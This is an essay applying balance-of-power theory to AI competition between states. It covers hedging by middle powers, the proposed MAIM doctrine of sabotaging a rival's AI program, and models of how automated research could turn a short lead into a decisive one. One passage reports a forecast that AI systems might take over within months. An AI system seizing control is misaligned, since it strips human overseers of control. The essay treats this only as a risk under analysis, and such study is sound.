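Most of the evidence for balancing used to come from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues studied other systems of states across more than 2,000 years and concluded that balancing is not a general law and that domination by one state is not inherently unstable. The eight case studies appear in full in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

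The theory failed completely in ancient China. By the third century BCE, Qin was the strongest of the seven large states that remained. The others formed coalitions against it several times, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered all six. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, and surrendered last.

In the Mediterranean, Rhodes and Pergamum balanced against the wrong power. Around 200 BCE, they feared Macedon and asked Rome for help against it. Rome defeated Macedon within a few years and controlled all of Greece by 146 BCE. In East Asia, neighbours such as Korea mostly accepted China's superior position for centuries and kept control of their own affairs in return.

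Europe fits the theory only in part. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over the last five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The more the sea power dominated, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. States were more likely to ally with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than other great powers' territory.

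The United States after 1991 looks like a sea power in this sense. By 2005 it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending, but no coalition of great powers formed against it. NATO expanded after the Soviet threat was gone, although Waltz had expected it to dwindle and eventually disappear. France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq through diplomacy, which some scholars call soft balancing, but they did not arm against the United States.

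Waltz explained the weak response by noting that earlier great wars left several great powers, which could form a new balance, while the Cold War left only one. He also correctly expected China to become a great power, but its rise is poor evidence of balancing. China would have wanted to grow rich whether or not the United States was dominant, and it grew rich largely by trading with the United States and its allies.

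In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that their evidence contradicted the strong form of the theory. He thought a weaker form might still hold, in which states care about relative power but do not necessarily restore a balance. Skeptics about AI can rely on this weaker form only if they also explain why a lead in AI would provoke effective resistance.

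### Why states hold back

Wohlforth and colleagues give three main reasons why states fail to balance against the leader. States leave resistance to others, domestic interests block the reforms that would make a state stronger, and nobody knows early enough which state will become the real threat. Geography is a fourth reason, because a neighbour usually looks more dangerous than a stronger state across an ocean.

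The first reason is a free-rider problem, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. A state's own benefit from joining a coalition is

increase in the chance of success × value of success.

One reason to expect serious balancing from China but little from smaller states is that a small state may lose more by joining the effort than its own contribution gains it. Suppose that containing the leader is worth 100 to each of ten states, that each would lose 20 by joining, and that each one that joins raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. A state that joins then gains 10 and loses 20, so it stays out, even though each would be 80 better off if all ten joined. A state large enough to raise the chance by 40 points would gain 40 and lose 20, so it has reason to act alone.

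A coalition against the United States would also have few resources to pool. Adam Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. If every other country had combined its clusters with China's, the coalition would have had about a third as much computing power as the United States.

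The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could harm American AI by withholding the chipmaking machines, processors and memory it depends on. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, the Netherlands is a NATO ally, and all three have used their position mostly to help the United States restrict China. The states best able to balance against the leader are therefore its own partners, and the American lead depends on their cooperation as much as on anything American companies invent.

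The research on sea powers suggests that these partners will stay loyal as long as the United States mainly sells them things. An army has to cross an ocean to threaten a distant state, but the exceptional view predicts AI that could disable that state's networks from anywhere, which would threaten it as directly as a neighbour's army does. If partners came to believe that the United States was close to having such AI, distance would no longer reassure them.

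### Balancing, hedging and bandwagoning in AI

Many governments now have an AI strategy, but most of these strategies have little to do with balancing. A useful test is whether a state would pursue the same policy if the leading state posed no threat. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best evidence is a state making a sacrifice that ordinary economic motives wouldn't justify.

| Conduct | What would count | What would not |
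|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Giving up better foreign technology to depend less on a rival, or hurrying AI into the armed forces to match it | Subsidising AI in factories to raise growth |
| External balancing | An agreement to pool chips and models against the leader, or to deny it supplies | A joint declaration on AI ethics |
| Hedging | Paying for domestic models or data centres as insurance while still buying from the leader | Buying from two suppliers to get a better price |
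| Bandwagoning | Dropping a rival's technology in return for access to the leader's | Using the leader's products because they are good |

China has refused most of the American chips it was offered, which meets the test for internal balancing. According to Segal, China has also developed a plan over the last decade for "military-civil fusion", which moves civilian technology such as AI quickly into the armed forces. But its plan to spread AI through its economy is mostly ordinary industrial policy, because it would make sense even if the United States did not exist.

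Hedging is the most common strategy among the middle powers, such as the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. According to Segal, they hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, chips or talent, and so depend less on Washington and Beijing, a goal many call AI sovereignty. Segal suspects it may be unattainable if frontier models keep needing enormous investment. The funding gap supports that suspicion. India's main AI program, approved in 2024, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, while private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024 alone.

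Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend that middle powers aim instead to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they argue these states can compete and even lead. This is much cheaper than building frontier models and fits the historical evidence that wide adoption matters more for growth than invention does. But middle powers would still depend on AI companies, which Segal points out could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or the regulation of online content. A middle power can partly protect itself by keeping copies of open-weight models and enough chips to run them, because no supplier can take those back.

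The United Arab Emirates is a clear case of bandwagoning. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment from its systems to satisfy American officials, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The country also funds its own series of models, Falcon, so a state can bandwagon and hedge at the same time.

Japan and South Korea are harder to classify. Both were early members of Pax Silica, a group the United States set up in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. If states balance against power, they are bandwagoning, because they have joined the strongest state. If states balance against threat, they are balancing against China, which is weaker than the United States but much closer. The second description fits better, since both were allied with the United States long before AI mattered.

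Many other countries use Chinese models, but that alone doesn't put them in a Chinese bloc, because they can use them without giving up American chips. In Africa, developers choose between American and Chinese models mainly on cost, access and control, according to Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment. A government would more clearly be siding with China if it let Huawei build its data centres and shut out American suppliers in return.

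### Two unequal AI powers

In January 2026, Colin Kahl forecast in Foreign Affairs an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies gain ground in cheaper models and physical uses of AI. Segal also calls the present distribution bipolar, and counts 40 notable models produced in the United States in 2024, 15 in China and three in Europe.

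As of late 2026, most of Kahl's forecast still looks right. The strongest models are American, Chinese models follow some months behind, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. No third country has reached the frontier. It is too early to say whether China is ahead in physical uses of AI. It has many industrial robots, but their number doesn't show how many depend on advanced AI.

But one cause that Kahl expected has mostly not materialised. He thought the American decision to sell China the H200 chip would make a divided outcome more likely, but Chinese companies received only small shipments. China remained the second AI power by making ingenious use of the chips it already had and those it could make, rent or smuggle.

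How unequal the two powers are depends on the measure. By Segal's figures, the United States has about 2.7 times as many notable models as China but five times as much computing power. Kahl puts the computing ratio at seven. The computing gap is much wider than the economic gap during the Cold War, when the Soviet economy at its relative peak was roughly half the size of the American one. If computing power becomes more important, for example because AI systems do more of the research, the same distribution of chips will look more unipolar.

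Companies complicate the analysis because most theories of the balance of power are about states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between the two superpowers. Segal compares the $109 billion of private American investment with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-military AI research in 2025. The US government also can't always command the companies it depends on. When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while still using its model in the war with Iran.

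A rival may not find that reassuring. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's success as part of American state power. Other governments will probably react the same way to an American company's breakthrough, whether or not Washington controls the company.

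### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

A state that can't match a leader or find allies against it could instead damage the leader's AI program. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would do this if a rival seemed close to dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

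The argument is that superintelligence in the hands of one state would threaten the survival of the others, and that governments understand this and so watch one another's programs closely. If a rival made a bid for sole control, they would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and moving up to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Because each state expects this, none tries to gain sole control. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

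Hendrycks and his colleagues propose that governments make this standoff safer by agreeing on which steps would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what large computing sites are used for.

The comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is misleading in one respect. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, so each side can wait until the other has attacked. MAIM works only if a state strikes before its rival's AI project succeeds. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable, when neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two differ, but reply that MAIM should be judged by whether it delays a dangerous race, not by whether it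 resembles nuclear deterrence.

The first practical difficulty is detection. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Spying also creates a problem, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal the means of building it.

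Rare events make false alarms especially likely. Suppose that there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 percent.

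About five out of six alarms would be false. But a government that expected sabotage to work, and thought foreign dominance ten times as bad as the conflict that sabotage might cause, would have reason to attack whenever the chance of a real bid for dominance was above 10 percent. It could therefore be rational to attack after every alarm, even though most would be false. Verification would reduce false alarms. If they occurred in only 1 percent of years, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 65 percent.

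Timing is the second difficulty. Sabotage works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < time from red line to decisive lead.

If the first three take two months, one month and one month, a rival that needs a year can be stopped, but one that needs three months can't. David Abecassis has argued that AI research done without people might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Years would, but some periods measured in months would not. They also suggest setting earlier red lines, though work that crossed an earlier line would be harder to tell apart from ordinary research.

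Critics also doubt that a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a rival by forcing it to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that doing so would reveal its intentions. They reasonably defend sabotage as a way to delay a program, but they concede much of the objection about deterrence.

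The last difficulty is escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Mazarr counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Both points can be true, because damaging one site is much easier than stopping a whole national effort. So a limited attack might delay the rival only briefly and still start a war.

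Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Past cases suggest that states sometimes attack the nuclear programs of weaker opponents, but they give little reason to expect an attack on a nuclear power. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. The 1981 attack did not end Iraq's efforts, and Iraq began a larger secret program afterward.

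Experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises behind the high estimates, including the assumption that China would expect to lose its power if the United States got superintelligence first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence would work only if both sides shared such beliefs, and that it would probably be temporary, because a program will need fewer large, visible sites as hardware and algorithms improve. They also point out that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation, which is the best argument for MAIM.

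### When the threat is hidden or sudden

Each kind of balancing takes a different amount of time. A state needs a decade or more to build an advanced chip industry and usually a year or more to build a large data centre. Allies may need months to agree on a common policy, and years if they have to give up profitable trade. Cyberattacks prepared in advance could take days. If one state gained a decisive lead within a few months, its rivals could use only what they already had, mainly their nuclear forces, their existing chips and models, and any access they had gained to the leader's networks.

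Other states might not notice the leader's advantage in time to use even those options. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, stresses that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments looking at the same evidence can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for more than a month before the company announced it. The most important advances could stay secret for longer if a government ordered it. The Greek states had decades to recognise Rome as a threat and still failed to unite against it.

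A gradual shift would give other states a better chance of balancing against the leader. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state an absolute advantage. Rivals could then see the danger grow, copy part of what the leader had and draw away its partners. Mazarr also reports that Chinese experts mostly view the competition as gradual, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China is therefore preparing for a long contest, in which balancing has time to work, and seems much less prepared for a sudden one.

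A leader can also try to prevent balancing by looking less threatening, as Walt's theory would suggest. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs and invest in surviving attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) likewise favours making AI infrastructure and defences more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience weakens MAIM, however, because data centres that can survive an attack are harder for rivals to sabotage.

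Patell and Guest describe two problems with promises of restraint. A leading state that becomes vastly stronger may no longer fear the penalties that made its promise believable, such as damage to its reputation. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people who hold it. Patell and Guest think restraint could still help, since rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, and a modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. But from January 2029, a successor will decide whether to keep any promise President Trump makes about superintelligence.

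## Whether a short lead could be enough

Alliances, chip factories and missile defences take years to build, while followers in AI are only months behind the leader. Skeptics conclude that any lead will vanish before the leader can do much with it. The best objection is that a short lead will matter far more once AI does the research that produces better AI.

### The argument from automated research

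In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could set off an "intelligence explosion". Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still.

Aschenbrenner (2024) applied the idea to rivalry between states. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. A rival six months behind could then have AI of roughly human ability while the leader had far more capable systems. Aschenbrenner thought it "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). He also warned that the lead would be worth little if a rival stole the model's weights.

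Amadori and colleagues also report that Anthropic had gone further in a 2023 pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". There is no sign of that yet, since Moonshot matched an Anthropic model within 64 days in late 2026. But the argument depends on AI doing most of the research, and people still do much of it.

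### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

When AI capability grows exponentially, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If a stronger feedback loop makes growth faster than exponential, that fraction shrinks over time.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled such a loop in 1985, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that digital researchers improve the computers they run on. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed, and so halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. In suitable units, capability is

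A(t) = 1 / (T − t),

where T is the date at which the curve becomes vertical. This is called hyperbolic growth.

When the leader is n months from T, its capability is 1/n. A follower on the same curve but L months behind still has n + L months to go, so its capability is 1/(n + L). The leader's advantage is therefore

(n + L) / n.

| Months until the leader reaches T | Advantage with a 3-month lag | Advantage with a 6-month lag |
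|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |

In this example, the follower never slows down and reaches every level exactly L months after the leader, but the leader gains more each month than it did the month before. If the follower is six months behind and has half the leader's capability, it must cut its lag to one month within the next five months just to stay at half.

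The formula assumes that both sides follow the same curve, so the follower neither copies the leader's discoveries nor suffers from having fewer chips. It also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. That cannot be true all the way to T, because each round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI agent may need only seconds to improve the software around a model, but training a better model takes months, and designing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades.

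A finite number of rounds of improvement, each with a finite gain, cannot produce infinite capability. Capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations shrank quickly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Capability may also have a ceiling, for example because chips or training data can no longer be improved.

Ord finds another path more plausible. Progress accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a very fast exponential, and finally levels off near a ceiling. A short lead could still matter a great deal on this path. Suppose that the hyperbola holds until the leader is m months from T, and that capability then keeps growing at the rate it has reached. Once the follower has entered the same phase, the leader's advantage settles at

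e^(L / m).

With a six-month lag, that is 2.7 if m is six months and 20 if m is two months. A minimum generation time therefore limits the gap but doesn't close it. A ceiling does close it, because the follower reaches the ceiling a few months after the leader. A leader that wanted lasting dominance would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, even if research sped up no further.

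It is much harder to say what such a lead would allow a state to do. Ord points out that the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. A sevenfold advantage in software efficiency lets the leader run seven times as many AI workers on the same chips, but those workers need not be any cleverer than the follower's.

### From faster software to a larger economy

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined with colleagues whether better software alone could produce accelerating growth. In the model, as Ord sets it out, A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the number of chips, so C × A is the amount of AI labour available for research. The rate of improvement is

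δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. The number β is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. With the number of chips fixed, the total power of A is 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the power is 1.2 and software improves ever faster. If β is 0.8, the power is 0.8 and software improves more slowly than exponentially, even though AI does all the work.

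Davidson applied similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). AGI and advanced robots would let a country turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two non-trading blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. Their shares would never change if both grew exponentially at the same rate, but under hyperbolic growth the larger bloc would be six times the size of the smaller by the time its own output had grown tenfold.

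The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. The United States would first need to pass 50 percent of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

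Forethought considers the spread of technology between states the most serious obstacle to a leader outgrowing the world. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in an existing German factory, and the new industry would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread, most likely by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

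### Whether acceleration has begun

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research concern programming, and they differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, compares several. A study by METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate the benefit, but a constant bias would not explain the rise. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of about two times.

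Small differences in the starting estimate greatly change the forecast. Kokotajlo assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that AI will have automated programming when the speed-up reaches 20. If the speed-up is two in August 2026, it reaches 20 about 21 months later, in spring 2028. Starting from the survey's figure of four gives autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

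In the autumn, METR published a broader estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. In AI 2027, their group's scenario of an intelligence explosion, they had expected that speedup five months later. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down.

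Recent results on Epoch AI's index also suggest acceleration. In August the frontier was at 161 points and rising by about 15 a year, according to Lifland and colleagues. In November Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a gain that would have taken about ten months at the earlier rate. But scores jump when new models are released, so a few months of data can't establish a new trend.

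The forecasts are less trustworthy than the measurements because they have changed so much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an estimate from earlier in 2026 that the speed-up from AI was only 17 percent of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point. AI's real contribution is unlikely to have gone from far behind that scenario to well ahead of it within months, so part of the change probably comes from how people measured it.

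METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model for depending too heavily on one uncertain number, how quickly time horizons accelerate. Changing that number could move the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model predicted more than 99 percent automation of AI research in late 2032, but METR made that prediction in February, before its estimate for Anthropic.

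Even good evidence of acceleration would not prove that an explosion was coming. Ord describes a capability that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. That is faster than exponential growth, but the curve would never become vertical if the pattern continued. Later growth depends on how far the generation time can fall and how quickly ideas run out, and early data provide little evidence about either.

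Some skeptics have changed their minds. Paul Christiano doubted in 2014 that a small project could outcompete the world. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause. But an AI takeover would not give the leading state any advantage, and the exceptional view requires an intelligence explosion that is both fast and under that state's control.

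### Models the public cannot use

Comparisons of public models leave out the time the leader keeps its best model to itself. For models of Mythos Preview's ability, that was three and a half months. With that delay added, a follower three months behind the public frontier would be six and a half months behind the leader. If the leader were six months from T, its advantage under the formula would be about 2.1 instead of 1.5.

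The leader could also deliberately lengthen the delay. It might sell a model good enough to keep its customers while using a much better one to develop the next. Public tests would still show a lag of about three months, so outsiders relying on them would not see that the real gap was growing. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, which would give governments a more direct warning.

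Withholding models is expensive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Lifland and colleagues, and a lab that stopped releasing models would lose customers to its American competitors. But if research becomes fast enough, a lab might gain more from using its chips for research than from serving customers, and a government could pay it to do so.

### How well the skeptics' replies hold up

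AI researchers need chips for experiments, and having more researchers does not produce more chips. This could slow an explosion a lot. If a share s of research time consists of waiting that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the rest u times as fast, the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s) / u).

If waiting for experiments takes up 30 percent of research time, making everything else 20 times as fast makes research only three times as fast. Speeding up everything else even more could not raise that above about 3.3. AI might also shorten the waiting, by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models. Lifland and colleagues slowed their forecast after accounting for the time needed to retrain models with new methods.

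But limited computing power slows followers more than the leader. American companies have about seven times as much of it as Chinese ones, so a shortage of computing power for experiments would delay an intelligence explosion in China longer than one in the United States. The limits would give other states more time to prepare, but those states might still not keep up.

Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect followers to catch up, because they affect the leader first. If capability grows more slowly than an exponential, the ratio between the leader's capability and that of a follower with a fixed lag shrinks over time. For example, if capability grows with the square of time, a follower six months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability at month 12 and about 81 percent at month 60. In the Forethought model, this argument holds if β is larger than λ. Nobody has measured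 either number precisely enough to settle the question, and both could change once AI does the research.

Skeptics also expect the leader's secrets to keep leaking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks through people would largely stop once AI systems did the research inside one company, because no human employee would know the important secrets. The reader also expects the leader's AI to be much better at keeping hackers out.

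Stealing the leader's model weights would help a follower more than it does today, though, because the follower would get an automated researcher as well as a product. If it could put the model to work within a month, it would then be about a month behind, but with fewer chips. The theft would have to happen before the leader had used its AI to improve its security. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

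The reply that followers can use the same research tools fails outright if the leader stops releasing models. While the leader sells its best model, every improvement speeds up both sides' research. Without access to that model, the follower has to rely on its own models and on open-weight ones, which are months older. This is close to the case the hyperbola describes, where each side can accelerate only with what it has built.

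Even if the leader releases nothing, it would still take time to turn AI into physical power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could defend their forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Factories also take time to build. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines and buildings might double in about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a six-month head start would give the leader only about 1.4 times the stock of a follower on the same path.

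Much faster growth in manufacturing would change this. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would need to double it every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion within nine months. He at first thought growth that fast was unlikely, but later decided it would be more plausible if an explosion in software came first.

The leader could also try to lengthen its lead by sabotaging its rivals' AI programs, since cyberattacks need no new factories. If sabotage added two years to the six-month lead and physical capital doubled every year, the leader could have almost six times as much of it as the follower. But a rival with nuclear weapons might retaliate, and it would still have those weapons while the leader was building its new factories.
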